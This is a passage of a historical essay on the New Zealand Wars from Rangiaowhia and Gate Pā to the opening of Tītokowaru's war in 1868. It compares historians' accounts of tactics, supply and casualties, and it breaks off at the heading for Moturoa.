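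The general delayed in front of Pāterangi mostly to collect carts, though his waiting soldiers thought he could not make up his mind. One of his staff had written in late January that he would probably go round the position. On the night of 20 February about a thousand men marched silently past the pā, and they reached Rangiaowhia at dawn the next day, a Sunday.

### Rangiaowhia

Joseph (2023), *Ngāti Apakura Gap-Filling Research Report*, found that Rangiaowhia belonged to Ngāti Apakura and Ngāti Hinetū, who regarded it as a safe place for women, children and old people during the war. Joseph, a legal scholar of Ngāti Apakura descent, wrote the report for the government's office for Māori–Crown relations. Māori also had some reason to trust the army. Belich writes that they understood non-combatants would be safe if they stayed away from the forts. Taylor, who defends the attack, accepts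 that the British made some promise of that kind, although it may not have named Rangiaowhia.

The troops came under fire from some of the houses and lost five men. They set fire to houses, and Pugsley writes that soldiers angry at their losses refused to accept surrenders and ignored officers who ordered them to stop firing. Taylor puts the number of Māori killed at 12. Joseph warns that the official reports and the Māori oral accounts conflict, and says only that the attack brought death and misery to many people. The survivors lost their homes and took refuge with Ngāti Maniapoto, Ngāti Raukawa, Ngāti Tūwharetoa and others.

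Taylor and Pugsley both argue that Rangiaowhia was a proper military target because its fields and mills fed the King's army. Taylor compares it with the British depot at Camerontown. Pugsley adds that O'Malley is wrong to call the village undefended, since Pāterangi existed to defend it. Their case is sound about the crops, because taking the Pāterangi garrison's food was the way for Cameron to beat it with the fewest losses. But an army can seize potatoes without shooting people who are trying to surrender, and unlike most depots in a war zone, the village held families who had gone there for safety. Pugsley points out that New Zealand soldiers also killed men who tried to surrender on the Somme and in the Second World War. That makes the killing at Rangiaowhia easier to understand, but those soldiers were attacking trenches, not a village. Ngāti Apakura, Waikato-Tainui, Ngāti Maniapoto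 and the Crown have since agreed on a process of reconciliation over the attack.

Cameron's men fell back to Te Awamutu the same day. The garrison of Pāterangi abandoned its forts, as he had hoped, and left a lot of food in the storage pits. On 22 February more than 500 of the garrison were digging in on the Hairini ridge, between Te Awamutu and Rangiaowhia, when 1,200 soldiers with artillery attacked. The trenches were unfinished, and the defenders had to flee, with 25 killed.

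Belich admires the march around Pāterangi but denies that it was decisive, because the Kīngitanga army got away. He sees Hairini as a limited rearguard action, a view Taylor calls "unsustainable" because the garrison could have left Pāterangi without fighting. But a few hours on the ridge could have given people at Rangiaowhia time to carry away food and belongings, which is the usual purpose of a rearguard. Belich is right that most of the King's fighters survived, but they lost 3,000 acres of wheat and vegetables at Rangiaowhia and nearby Kihikihi, with enough potatoes to feed the British field force through the coming winter.

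### Ōrākau

At the end of March about 300 people from several tribes, including women and children, began building a pā at Ōrākau, a few kilometres beyond Kihikihi. Rewi Maniapoto led them. Their fort, like Kaipopo, was a low earthwork without a stockade. Taylor says the site was badly chosen and had no strategic value. Pugsley notes that it stood on a bullock track, and thinks it belonged with the other works that blocked the army's roads. But a position across a track is of limited use if the enemy can surround it, and the British did so at once.

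On the afternoon of 31 March the garrison beat off several British assaults. The British then stopped charging and dug a sap towards the pā, as Pratt had done at Waitara. Hitiri Te Paerata, one of the defenders, told Parliament in 1888 that they had no water and chewed raw potatoes to ease their thirst. When their bullets ran out they fired peach stones and plugs of wood. The British issued some 40,000 cartridges in a single day and had plenty of shells and hand grenades.

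On 2 April Cameron called on them to surrender. They answered that they would fight on for ever, and that afternoon they walked out of the pā together and broke through the British line towards the Pūniu River, with the fighters around the chiefs, women and children. Troops shot at them all the way. Taylor counts 160 dead and 50 wounded, about two in every three people in the pā. It was the worst outcome of any siege in the campaign. The garrisons at Ōhaeawai and Ruapekapeka had chosen when to leave and had forest behind them, but the people at Ōrākau left in daylight, after three days without water, through an enemy who was waiting for them.

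The Pūniu River then formed the border between the King's people and the settlers until 1881, and the Crown took most of the land north of it. Gabel (2025) reported in *Historic Waikato war battle site to be returned to descendants* that the Ōrākau battlefield would be returned to the defenders' descendants.

### Did supply decide the campaign?

Taylor argues that the quality of British supply, and a strategy that used it, mattered more to the outcome than any advantage in numbers. On this view, Cameron won by keeping his own men fed and then taking the food of opponents who had to farm, outlasting them as Pratt had hoped to do in Taranaki.

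Supply shaped much of the campaign. Cameron's force quadrupled between July and December 1863, but the extra men did not by themselves make it stronger, and by January they had brought the supply line close to collapse. The loss of one small steamer nearly forced thousands of men to retreat down the river. The strongest forts in the country fell without an assault once Cameron had enough carts to feed a force behind them.

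Other parts fit less well. The raids of 1863 stopped the army by threatening its supplies, but it got moving again mainly because regulars came from India and militia from Australia to guard the road. Rangiriri fell because Cameron had enough soldiers to attack two sides of it and absorb some losses. Taylor writes that British power lay in out-producing and out-lasting Māori "in resources and personnel", which includes numbers of men as well as supplies. He also says he studied Māori supply only where it touched the British story, so he has less evidence of how badly Māori fed themselves than of how well the British did.

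Taylor says that Māori had lost the battle of Ōrākau before it began, because Cameron had taken their food. Food did run short there, but the defenders suffered most from thirst and lack of ammunition, and Rangiaowhia had supplied neither water nor ammunition. They had no water because the British surrounded the pā before they could bring any in. Maungatautari, a mountain east of the Waipā plain, also fits Taylor's explanation poorly. Tāmihana's people left their strong forts there in early April, before Cameron could attack, although there was still food around them. Belich suggested that they had run out of supplies, but Taylor rejects this because the troops found ploughs there and one witness described well-cultivated land.

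Supply and numbers are therefore hard to separate. In July 1863 Cameron had a good road, a trained transport corps and 3,000 men, who could hold little more than the road. By January he had 12,000 men, but they could not move until the carts and boats caught up. Māori could win time by attacking the supply system while it was stretched, as they did at Camerontown, but after September they put most of their strength into forts that the steamers or carts could go around. The capture of Maungatautari freed Cameron to take troops to Tauranga, on the coast from which the King's supporters had been sending food inland.

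## Gate Pā and Te Ranga, 1864

British troops had been at Tauranga for three months when Cameron arrived from the Waikato. In January 1864, while Cameron was still collecting supplies for his advance on Pāterangi, Grey sent about 600 men by sea to occupy Te Papa, a mission station on a narrow peninsula in Tauranga harbour. Fighters from the East Coast passed through the district on their way to join the King's forces, and Simons, in *Overview*, calls the district an important part of the Māori supply system. Cameron also hoped that a landing would draw away some of the men facing him. Grey's orders, quoted in Liddle's *Gateway to Tauranga's History*, were to intercept armed parties but "not adopt any aggressive movement against natives".

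The landing did bring men home. Pae Korokī's *Ngāi Te Rangi and the Battle of Pukehinahina (Gate Pā)*, an account from the tribe's side, counts 109 men from three Ngāi Te Rangi hapū who had fought in the Waikato and turned back when they heard about the troops. It denies that Tauranga Māori sent food or ammunition to the Waikato, and says nobody has ever proved that they did. Liddle and Simons both accept that supplies went from Tauranga to the Waikato.

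The government also wanted land. According to Pae Korokī, 15 days before the troops landed, Colonial Treasurer Reader Wood sailed for England to raise a £3 million loan with confiscated Tauranga land as part of the security. O'Malley (2019), in *The war in Tauranga, which pretends history never happened there*, adds that officials had already picked Tauranga for one of a chain of military posts across the island. The blockade had a military purpose, since Tauranga men were fighting in the Waikato, but ministers had plans for the land before the fighting at Tauranga began. The Waitangi Tribunal later found that the Crown had breached the Treaty by landing troops there and attacking local Māori (Scoop, *Waitangi Tribunal releases Te Raupatu o Tauranga Moana report*).

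### Puhirake's challenge

Tauranga Māori took the landing as the start of a war. Ngāi Te Rangi, under their rangatira Rāwiri Puhirake, repaired an old earthwork at Waoku, well inland, and put a palisade round it. When nobody attacked it, Puhirake moved closer and prepared a second pā at Poteriwhi, on the Wairoa River. The Department of Conservation also lists a hilltop pā called Tawhiti Nui, where about a hundred people waited behind trenches and bunkers. The British left all of them alone. Lieutenant-Colonel Henry Greer, who commanded at Te Papa, had orders not to start a fight. As long as he obeyed them, a fort in the hills was useless to Puhirake.

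Puhirake wrote to the British offering them a choice of pā to attack, and a formal challenge named 1 April as the day. A letter sent with the challenge at the end of March set out how his side would fight. They would spare anyone who surrendered and any wounded soldier who made it clear that he had finished fighting, and they would not harm civilians, including Pākehā women and children. O'Malley credits the drafting to Henare Wiremu Taratoa, a young Anglican lay reader. Cowan, in *The New Zealand wars*, describes him as a former mission teacher who framed the rules with other chiefs.

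The letter reached Te Papa about five weeks after the killing at Rangiaowhia, but it is not known whether the killing prompted it. The Tauranga historian Buddy Mikaere, a descendant of a Gate Pā defender, and Simons have suggested that the rules go back to arguments during the first Taranaki war. British officers did not know what to make of the letter and ignored it. It is very unlikely that the Geneva Convention later took in the rules, although Liddle repeats a suggestion from a television documentary that it did. European governments signed the convention in August 1864, less than five months after Puhirake's letter, and a conference in Geneva had agreed its main principles the year before.

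On 16 April Puhirake's people began a new pā on Pukehinahina, a ridge about five kilometres from Te Papa on the boundary between mission and Māori land. The soldiers named it Gate Pā after a gate in the boundary fence. The pā was too close to the British camp to ignore. Cameron landed on 21 April with reinforcements and took over the operation.

Puhirake might have had far more men. About 700 fighters from the East Coast were marching to join the King's side through the territory of Te Arawa, the tribes around Rotorua, most of whom supported the Crown. Te Arawa fought them at Lake Rotoiti early in April. Later that month the East Coast men reached Maketū, on the coast south-east of Tauranga, and besieged a British redoubt. On 28 April the warship *Falcon* and a gunboat shelled them from the sea, and Te Arawa and the Forest Rangers chased them along the beach. Osborne, in *Context*, puts the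 East Coast losses at about a hundred killed or wounded. When the British attacked Gate Pā the next day, the East Coast force was scattered among the swamps and could not help Puhirake.

### Pene Taka Tuaia's pā

Pene Taka Tuaia of Ngāi Te Rangi designed the pā. O'Malley writes that Pene Taka had seen Ōhaeawai and Ruapekapeka at close range, and NZHistory repeats a tradition that he learnt his engineering in the Northern War. He had much less time to build than Kawiti. If building began on 16 April, as Simons and O'Malley both write, it took 13 days, though the Department of Conservation dates the start to early April.

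The ridge narrowed between a swampy stream on the west and the Waimapu Estuary on the east. A trench ran across it, with two redoubts on the high ground. NZHistory gives the main redoubt as about 80 metres by 18. Plans from the time show it as nearer 90 by 18, and *The Cyclopedia of New Zealand* gives about 64 by 27. The smaller redoubt, just to the west, measured about 26 metres by 18.

The main redoubt had three lines of trenches, roofed with timber and heaped with earth. The smaller redoubt had two. Traverses and bends broke up the trenches, as at Ōhaeawai. Tuaia also dug many small rua instead of a few large ones, so a shell that broke through a roof would hit only a few men.

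From the front, the British could see a light fence, partly of posts and rails, around some low heaps of earth. The officers who studied it were unimpressed, but they had missed the main change from Kawiti's forts, which had relied on a wall of heavy trunks to keep attackers out. Big guns could smash that kind of wall. Gate Pā had no such wall and protected its garrison entirely below ground, so the guns could flatten everything above the surface and leave the men and their firing positions largely intact.

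However, nothing would keep the attackers out, and the garrison would have to shoot them from trenches under their feet. This was riskier than the older design, because a defender in a covered trench with soldiers above him had no easy way out if the fight went badly.

About 200 men, mostly Ngāi Te Rangi, held the main redoubt under Puhirake. The smaller redoubt, under Wi Koka, had a garrison of about 40, most of them from Koheriki, a Ngāti Paoa hapū from the Hauraki district. Most modern accounts give a total of 230 to 250. Prickett, in *Maori Casualties at Pukehinahina (Gate Pa), 29 April 1864*, prefers "under 200", the number a wounded prisoner, Reweti, gave the day after the battle, because the larger figures come from recollections recorded decades later. The defenders carried mainly old flintlock muskets, cheap shotguns and tomahawks (Osborne, 2012, *Gate Pa (Pukehinahina) Historic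 Battle Site*).

Women had helped build the pā, and Puhirake's side sent them away before the battle. Hēni Te Kiri Karamū, a young woman of Te Arawa descent who had fought with her Koheriki relatives since 1863, stayed because she would not leave her brother.

### 29 April by the clock

Cameron brought 1,700 men and 15 guns. One of the guns, a 110-pounder Armstrong from the warship *Esk*, was the heaviest used in the wars of 1863–64. The others were two 40-pounder and two 6-pounder Armstrongs, two 24-pounder howitzers, two 8-inch mortars and six small Coehorn mortars. According to Osborne, they stood in four batteries, between 320 and 730 metres from the pā.

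They fired for about an hour on the afternoon of 28 April. That evening Cameron made a feint against the front of the pā while 700 men of the 68th Regiment marched round the edge of the estuary and took up a position behind it. He meant to stop the garrison from slipping away, as many others had done. Nine of the officers who were to lead the attack had dinner at the mission house with Archdeacon Alfred Brown and his wife. Only one, the army surgeon William Manley, survived the battle.

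According to Simons's *Timeline*, the battle began at seven in the morning, when someone in the pā fired a shot and Cameron's guns replied. Hēni said the first shell killed two lay readers, Hōri and Iraihia, who were leading prayers in the open. Hōri Ngātai, a Ngāi Te Rangi defender aged 25, remembered only one man dying then, and gave him a different name. Some hours later Te Wano, a tohunga (priest or ritual expert), died in the same way while reciting karakia (ritual chants) in the open.

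At noon gunners took a 6-pounder (Osborne says two guns) across the swamp to high ground on the west and fired into the smaller redoubt. Some defenders must have stayed or soon returned, because people in that redoubt were shooting hard four hours later, although Simons writes that the gunfire cleared them out. The heavy Armstrongs fired at the corner of the main redoubt on the British right. It rained steadily, and the shells turned the loose soil of the banks to mud.

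The 110-pounder stopped firing at about three o'clock, after 100 rounds. By then the guns had broken a gap in the defences, and there was no sign of life in the pā. Cameron ordered the assault at four. The storming party was 150 men of the 43rd Regiment under Lieutenant-Colonel Booth and 150 sailors and marines under Commander Hay of the *Harrier*. Another 170 men of the 70th Regiment lay hidden in the fern, ready to follow them into the breach, and 300 more waited in reserve.

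Booth and Hay decided to go in together, with their men four abreast. Pugsley has called this a "clumsy formation". They got through the breach easily and soon controlled most of the main redoubt. One soldier reported to Cameron that the pā had fallen.

Then the defenders began shooting men from below, through gaps at ground level. The soldiers could see little of them but the muzzles of their guns. Booth led many of the 43rd towards the smaller redoubt, where he was mortally wounded. The breach was close to that redoubt, so its garrison could also fire into the side of the crowd in the main work. Ngātai, quoted in the Bay of Plenty Times, said his side then rose from the rifle pits "as if vomited from the bowels of the earth" and fought hand to hand. The reserve pushed into the same narrow breach. Hundreds of men were now jammed among the trenches with few officers left to direct them, and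 they broke and ran.

By Osborne's account, more than a hundred men were killed or wounded in less than ten minutes. Cameron thought it was too late in the day to attack again.

### Thirty tons of iron

According to NZHistory, shellfire killed at most 15 defenders. Pae Korokī reports that the British fired 30 tons of shot and shell, roughly twenty times as much per square yard as at the Somme in 1916, but cites no source for either figure.

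The figure of 30 tons for the bombardment is possible, but it looks more like an upper limit than a count. The 110-pounder's 100 rounds weighed about five tons. One round from each of the other 14 guns would together weigh roughly 300 pounds, if an 8-inch mortar shell weighed about 45 pounds and a Coehorn shell around ten. If those guns also fired 100 rounds each, the total would be about 18 tons. To reach 30, they would have had to fire nearly 190 rounds each, or one every two and a half minutes for eight hours. This is possible because lighter guns could fire faster than the 110-pounder.

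Thirty tons for 15 deaths is two tons for every man killed, and even 18 tons would be more than one. The real figure was probably much higher. Thomas Smith, the government's Civil Commissioner at Tauranga, saw 19 Māori bodies laid out the next morning and reported that shot or shell had killed no more than four or five of them. If he was right, 30 tons works out at between six and seven and a half tons for each man killed. At least two of those four or five were probably men who had stood up in the open to pray. The British found one body that a shell had cut in two, and Lieutenant Horatio Robley sketched the remains of a "Christian preacher" in the pā.

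The comparison with the Somme is weaker because much of the bombardment missed the two redoubts, which covered about 2,100 square metres between them, and the comparison assumes that the full weight of shell landed on them. The range was very short for the big guns, some shots missed the pā, and according to one account the 68th Regiment, behind the pā, was in more danger than the garrison. The shells also held gunpowder, which is much less destructive than the high explosive of 1916. Even so, this was the heaviest bombardment of the war, and nearly everyone who stayed under cover survived it.

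The guns did open a way in, as Cameron wanted. They also seem to have convinced him that nobody was left to defend it.

### A trap, or luck?

Belich argued that the defenders planned to let the British believe their guns had killed or driven out the garrison, draw the storming party into the pā, and open fire when it was too late for the soldiers to get out. In *Victory at Gate Pa?*, Mikaere and Simons reject this and think the battle simply unfolded that way. O'Malley, reviewing the book, points out that Ngātai remembered Puhirake ordering the defenders to hold their fire until he gave the signal. Pae Korokī quotes the order as "not to utter a word or fire a shot until the proper time came".

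The order to hold fire was surely real, but it doesn't prove that the garrison planned to let the British in. The garrison of Ōhaeawai had also held its fire, and it had no such plan. Accounts also disagree about when the firing at Gate Pā began. O'Malley writes that the British met hardly any resistance until they were inside, while NZHistory describes "very sharp fire" starting almost as soon as Booth waved his men forward. Ngātai, in Mair's *The Story Of Gate Pa, April 29th, 1864* (1937), says that the garrison fired once the British were well within range, and that the British charged on through the fire and over the broken walls. If Ngātai is right, the garrison tried to stop them outside and failed.

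The other explanation is that some defenders of the main redoubt ran out the back when the British got in, and the 68th drove them back. The British inside saw Māori pouring in from behind, took them for reinforcements and panicked. Ngātai's evidence also supports the first part of this. A typescript of his 1903 talk in Wellington names two men, Te Kani and Te Keni, who died with "a number of other men" while trying to break through the 68th's line during the battle. Te Papa preserves his remark that those in the eastern part of the large pā stood firm, which suggests that others did not. Men following a plan are unlikely to have run into 700 soldiers in daylight.

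The panic also had causes on the British side. Ten officers were killed or mortally wounded, many of them early, and the storming party combined soldiers and sailors under two separate commanders. Liddle mentions that British troops shot some of their own side. Cameron had placed a line of troops behind the pā to trap the garrison, but it sent defenders back into the fight when he most needed them to leave.

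The British defeat was only partly planned. Tuaia had designed hidden trenches from which men could shoot soldiers already inside the pā, and Puhirake had ordered silence. Belich is right that both were deliberate. But the British took more of the pā than Puhirake can have intended, and some of his men gave up the position before the 68th sent them back. The design made a British defeat possible, and luck probably turned it into a rout. Mikaere and Simons have the better account of the last few minutes.

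### The night

Rain kept falling after dark, and wounded soldiers lay in the pā among the defenders. Hēni heard Booth and others crying out and took them water, which she poured into her hands for them to drink. Later reports credited Taratoa, perhaps because soldiers found his copy of the rules two months later. A window in the bishop's chapel at Lichfield, in England, commemorates him for it. Cowan, who interviewed Hēni in 1919, was sure that she had done it, and O'Malley sees no reason to doubt her. She told Cowan that she had not known about the written rules at the time.

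Puhirake had told his people that they could take the soldiers' guns but must touch nothing else, and the garrison obeyed. A British report in the *Taranaki Herald* noted that watches, rings and money were still on the bodies, and that the only tomahawk wounds came from the fighting. Before daylight the garrison took the guns and as many of the wounded as they could carry, and left past the 68th Regiment, whose line was stretched too thin to stop them in the dark. Cameron's men found the pā empty in the morning.

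### Counting the dead

The British losses vary a little from one account to the next:

| Source | British killed | British wounded | Māori killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NZHistory | 35 | 75 | not given separately |
| Osborne | 33 | 73 | 29 |
| O'Malley | 31 | 80 | 19–32 |
| Simons | 30 | 80 | 25–30 |
| Prickett | not counted | not counted | about 30 |

The totals for British casualties all fall between 106 and 111, so the sources differ mostly over how many of the wounded to count as dead. These totals equal more than a third of the 300-man storming party, though some of the casualties must have been among the troops who followed it in.

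Māori losses are harder to establish. Cameron thought they must have been very heavy, although his men found only about twenty bodies. Prickett consulted two lists of names from the days after the battle. Smith made one for the government, and the *Daily Southern Cross* of Auckland printed the other on 5 May. Both began with the 19 bodies that soldiers had laid in a row on the morning of 30 April. Local Māori identified the bodies for a European, who wrote down the names as he heard them.

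Prickett compared the two lists name by name, allowing for mishearing and for typesetters who confused a handwritten *n* with a *u*. He treats the 13 names that appear on both as confirmed. Two more are on only one list, but Hēni or Ngātai also named them, which makes 15. He then added people who were not in the row. A search party found the body of a chief, Piwharangi, in the swamp on 4 May, and four wounded prisoners died in the British hospital. His total is 24 recorded deaths.

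His own estimate is higher, because the *Daily Southern Cross* reported that Māori admitted to thirty killed and missing, and a figure given at the time is more likely to be right than one remembered later. Ngātai's figure of about 25 dates from 39 years after the battle, and Hēni gave Cowan her account after 55 years. Mair's count of about 45 relies on his mistaken belief that the British had found 29 bodies. Prickett's list, which he calls preliminary, has 20 names for 19 bodies and leaves out Hōri and Iraihia, the men Hēni saw killed at prayer. Nobody knows how many wounded people escaped and died at home.

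The newspaper also reported that ten of the 19 had died in the pā and nine in the swamp during the retreat, so getting out of the pā was about as dangerous as fighting in it.

### Te Ranga, 21 June

Cameron went back to Auckland and left Greer in command, with new orders to patrol aggressively and to attack at once if he found Māori digging in or starting a pā. Under Greer's January orders, Puhirake had been free to build wherever he liked for three months.

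In the weeks after Gate Pā, Puhirake gained allies. Ngāti Rangiwewehi, an Arawa tribe that had not followed the rest of Te Arawa to the British side, sent men, and so did Ngāti Pikiao of Lake Rotoiti. A party of Ngāti Porou came from the East Coast. In June, Puhirake and his allies began a new pā at Te Ranga, about five kilometres inland of Gate Pā. The site was similar, a level ridge with steep gullies on either side and the main track inland running along it.

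Greer marched out on the morning of 21 June with about 600 men and found Māori digging defences at Te Ranga. (Osborne dates the fight a day earlier.) According to Pae Korokī, Puhirake had sent a messenger challenging Greer to come and fight in three days. Greer answered "ka pai", or "good", and ordered his men to march almost before the messenger had left the barracks. Cowan and Simons mention no challenge and write that a patrol discovered the works. Either way, Greer had orders to attack. Te Ara reports that Māori regarded the attack as treachery after the kindness they had shown the wounded at Gate Pā.

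The pā was barely started. The Department of Conservation cites a description from the time of a semicircle about 225 metres long, with 43 pits, each 1.8 metres by 1.2 and about 1.35 metres deep, separated by earth traverses 90 centimetres wide. The pits and traverses together would fill only about half that length, so there must have been gaps. Even at a tight four men to a pit, there was room for only about 170 of the 500 or 600 people there. There was no fence, and no account of the fight mentions a shelter or a second line of trenches.

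Greer sent back for reinforcements, spread his men out as skirmishers and kept up fire from the front and both sides for about two hours. About 220 more men arrived soon after noon with one 6-pounder Armstrong gun. Greer then ordered a charge along the whole front. The defenders fired as the British crossed the level ground, but most aimed too high, and they had no time to reload. They fought with gun butts and tomahawks, and some kept fighting after being bayoneted. The British cleared the trenches within a few minutes. The survivors ran for the gullies, and cavalry chased them for several miles.

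The British lost 13 killed and 39 wounded. Estimates of the Māori dead range from about 110 to 130, though O'Malley goes as high as 200. Cowan thought more than half died by the bayonet. The dead included thirty of the Ngāti Porou party and nearly all of the fifty Ngāti Pikiao. Puhirake and Taratoa were also killed. Taratoa was carrying the orders for the day, which opened with a prayer and ended with a verse from Romans about feeding a hungry enemy and giving him drink. The British buried 108 Māori in the pits the defenders had dug.

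### Why the second battle went the other way

The two battles were unusually alike. Puhirake led both defences and Cameron's regiments made both attacks, on similar ground, less than eight weeks apart. The odds were better for Māori at Te Ranga. Greer had about 800 men against at least 500, while at Gate Pā Cameron had outnumbered the garrison by about seven to one. Greer also had only one small gun, compared with Cameron's 15.

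The defenders' lack of time mattered most. It left them without the covered trenches and small shelters that had been decisive in April, and left most of them with no cover. Their line was also only one trench deep, so when the soldiers reached it, there were no defenders behind it to fire on them.

The attack also differed from the one at Gate Pā, where the whole storming party had to squeeze through a gap in one corner. NZHistory's *Hori Ngatai* notes that at Te Ranga the British could attack all along the line. There was no crush at a breach, and losing a few officers would not have stopped everyone. Greer waited for his reinforcements and so lost some of the advantage of surprise. If he had also waited overnight, Puhirake's defences would probably have been much harder to storm.

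Some of the difference came from the troops. The 43rd had been accused of cowardice for running at Gate Pā and wanted revenge. Several of the Māori parties at Te Ranga had come a long way and had never fought under Puhirake. These things may have raised the number of dead, but they don't explain how the British took the trenches so quickly. The British had also beaten Māori at Mahoetahi in 1860, and at Hairini four months before Te Ranga, by catching them in new or half-built works.

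Puhirake had little choice about the risk. A pā built of earth and timber in two weeks is strong because the enemy does not know the ground and its defenders lose little by abandoning it, but its builders need those two weeks undisturbed. Grey's cautious orders had given Puhirake that time at Gate Pā, and Cameron had learnt how much it helped the defenders.

### What Te Ranga cost

On 21 and 25 July, 578 people of Ngāi Te Rangi and Ngāti Ranginui submitted at Te Papa and handed over 165 guns. Osborne writes that most of these were old and nearly useless, and that the tribes kept their better weapons, along with some of the rifles from Gate Pā. Greer promised to protect the tribes, and the Crown later confiscated part of their land.

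Mikaere told the *Bay of Plenty Times* that Tauranga Māori had lost "a whole generation of their leaders" at Te Ranga. Cowan thought Ngāti Rangiwewehi's losses pushed many of the survivors towards Pai Mārire when the religion reached the lakes soon afterwards. Several years later, people at Tauranga moved Puhirake's body from the pits at Te Ranga to the mission cemetery and buried him beside Booth.

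The British had won, but New Zealand could not afford their army of about 10,000 men. Osborne reports that the colonial government was paying about £40 a year for each infantryman and £70 for each gunner, which works out at more than £400,000 a year. At the end of 1864 the government adopted a policy of "self-reliance", under which it would send the imperial regiments home and fight its wars with its own forces and its Māori allies.

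## Tītokowaru's war, 1868–69

The British Army left New Zealand gradually. In January 1865 Cameron led a large force north from Whanganui into south Taranaki. He kept to the open country near the coast and bypassed Weraroa, a strong pā above the Waitotara River. Grey quarrelled with him over this, and in July occupied the abandoned pā himself with colonial troops and Whanganui Māori. Cameron sailed for home in August. The following summer, Major-General Trevor Chute led about 700 men through the same district. By the Department of Conservation's count, they destroyed seven fortified pā and 21 other settlements in six weeks.

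Most of the British regiments had left New Zealand by the end of 1866, though the last, the 18th Royal Irish, stayed at Whanganui until 1870. In 1867 the colony put its policy of self-reliance into practice by creating the Armed Constabulary, which Simons calls the country's first national army. Militia and short-service volunteers supplemented it.

### Why some Māori fought for the government

The government could not have fought these campaigns without kūpapa, who made up nearly a third of the column at Te Ngutu o te Manu in September 1868 and more than half of the one at Moturoa in November. They came from several tribes, and local quarrels and dangers explain their choices better than general loyalty to the Crown does.

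The lower Whanganui tribes had lived beside the town for a generation and did not want war to come down their river. In May 1864 they fought upriver followers of Pai Mārire at Moutoa Island to stop them reaching the town. The next year they built a pā at Koriniti to defend the river and the town. Their best-known leader in 1868 was Keepa Te Rangihiwinui, whom Pākehā called Major Kemp.

Ngāti Apa, who lived south of Whanganui, served in the colonial column. In late 1868 they also built a gunfighter pā at Parewanui because they feared Tītokowaru would reach them. Te Arawa had fought in 1864 to keep the East Coast war parties out of their territory. On the East Coast, Ngāti Porou fought a war among themselves over Pai Mārire in 1865, and the winning side, which had government help, sent men to Taranaki in 1869.

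In return, kūpapa leaders got weapons, pay and standing with the government. Keepa and Henare Kepa Te Ahururu won the New Zealand Cross, the colony's highest award for bravery. Keepa also kept an armed following that he could use in his own disputes. In 1872 he built a pā beside Lake Horowhenua, and a hapū of Ngāti Huia fortified a ridge nearby against him.

But kūpapa died fighting for the government, and they had to fight people they knew. Their service did not guarantee that they would keep their land either, since the confiscations included land owned by people who had not fought the Crown. Some changed sides. Katene Tūwhakaruru, who had once served with the government, led a charge against its troops at Te Ngutu o te Manu on the day that a Whanganui man killed one of his young children. Government officers also offended their Māori allies. The historian Alan Ward, reviewing Belich's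 *I Shall Not Die* in New Zealand Books, mentions the officers' tactlessness as one cause of the defeats that followed.

### From peace march to provocation

Riwha Tītokowaru, a leader of the Ngā Ruahine people of south Taranaki, had taught for ten years in a Methodist mission and then fought the British in 1864–65. He became a follower of Pai Mārire and inherited much of the authority of its founder, Te Ua Haumēne, when Te Ua died in 1866. Throughout 1867 he led a march for peace around the settlements and military posts as far south as Whanganui, and persuaded other rangatira to accept the military settlers already there.

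The government kept surveying more of the confiscated land, including land that Māori thought they could not live without. The rangatira agreed to respond with muru, the customary plundering of an offender's property, and their people took settlers' horses. The local magistrate, James Booth, led troops into villages to arrest those he held responsible. On 9 June 1868 warriors killed three military settlers.

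Tītokowaru had about 60 fighters then, too few to storm the colonial base at Waihī Redoubt. Before dawn on 12 July, his men went round Waihī and attacked Turuturumōkai, a nearby outpost with a garrison of 22. They killed ten and wounded six before help arrived, and lost three of their own. Māori had lost far more men in their 1861 attack on Pratt's No. 3 Redoubt.

The attackers cut out the heart of the garrison's commander, Captain Frederick Ross, and offered it to the god of war in a ritual called whāngai hau. Tītokowaru also wrote that his throat was always open for human flesh, although he seems never to have eaten any. According to NZHistory's *Tītokowaru's war*, he knew that this would unnerve the settlers, and he may also have hoped to attract Māori who wanted a return to older ways. This also made the colonial commander, Lieutenant-Colonel Thomas McDonnell, less patient. After seeing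 the bodies at Turuturumōkai, he told one of his officers that he would have revenge.

### Te Ngutu o te Manu, 7 September 1868

Tītokowaru's village, Te Ngutu o te Manu ("the beak of the bird"), stood in a forest clearing about eight kilometres from Waihī. Pou-whareumu Toi, who was a child there in 1868, described its defences to Cowan fifty years later. A tall stockade of tōtara, a durable native timber, had a ditch outside it and a low bank inside. The ditch stopped on the west, where a stream with a steep bank ran close to the fence. Toi did not think the place formidable. But the defenders had cut loopholes in several large hollow trees and posted sharpshooters high in the branches of others.

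McDonnell made two attempts on the village in August. In the second, on 21 August, he destroyed part of it but lost four men killed and eight wounded, according to Archives New Zealand's *List of soldiers killed and wounded*. On 7 September he marched out again, just after midnight. Cowan's *The New Zealand wars* puts his force at 360 men, although the units it lists add up to 380. About 110 were kūpapa. Many of the others were recruits from Wellington who had never fought in the bush.

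McDonnell was looking for another village, Te Ruaruru, which he believed lay deeper in the forest. The old trail he was following disappeared, and his men spent hours cutting through vines. In the afternoon a Whanganui man climbed a tree and saw smoke. The kūpapa surprised a sentry's camp and killed a man and two small children. The column then came to a clearing, and the defenders opened fire before the officers knew they had reached the back of Te Ngutu o te Manu.

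The troops could see the stockade but almost none of the people shooting at them. Captain John Roberts, who commanded the rearguard, said he fired at the fence mainly to make a noise. The recruits crowded together, which made them easier to hit. With enemies on three sides, McDonnell decided he could not take the pā, or hold it if he did. He sent the wounded off and followed with about eighty men, while others stayed behind without clear orders. Major Gustavus von Tempsky, the colony's most famous bush fighter, died there waiting for the order to charge. Roberts gathered 58 men and hid with them in the forest within earshot of the pā until the moon rose at about two in the morning. He got them back to Waihī at eight.

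Cowan counts 24 dead and 26 wounded. The veteran Gascoyne, in *Soldiering in New Zealand*, gives 44 casualties, of whom 16 were killed. McDonnell claimed to have killed 28 of the enemy, but Māori disputed this, and NZHistory gives three. McDonnell's figure is hard to believe. Tītokowaru had only about 60 men when the fighting began, and a force that had lost nearly half of them is unlikely to have chased the column until dusk, even with help from nearby villages.

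Tītokowaru cannot have planned the whole battle. McDonnell reached the village by accident, from the back, and Toi said there were only thirty or forty men in the pā. The others, who were two or three miles away shooting cattle, ran back when they heard the guns and caught the troops in a crossfire. Tītokowaru had prepared a method that did not depend on where the enemy came from. Most of his men left the stockade and fought from the trees, as Hapurona's men had fought from the fern at Puketakauere.

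The troops probably never attacked the fence, though accounts differ. NZHistory describes an immediate frontal assault by Major William Hunter. But Roberts remembered only waiting for orders, and Cowan wrote that Hunter and von Tempsky both asked to charge and McDonnell refused. McDonnell explained in his dispatch why he did not rush the pā.

Roberts and Cowan both believed a charge would have succeeded. They were probably right about the stockade, which had few men left in it. But the soldiers would then have held a fenced village in a clearing, with the defenders still in the forest around them.

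### Moturoa, 7 November 1868

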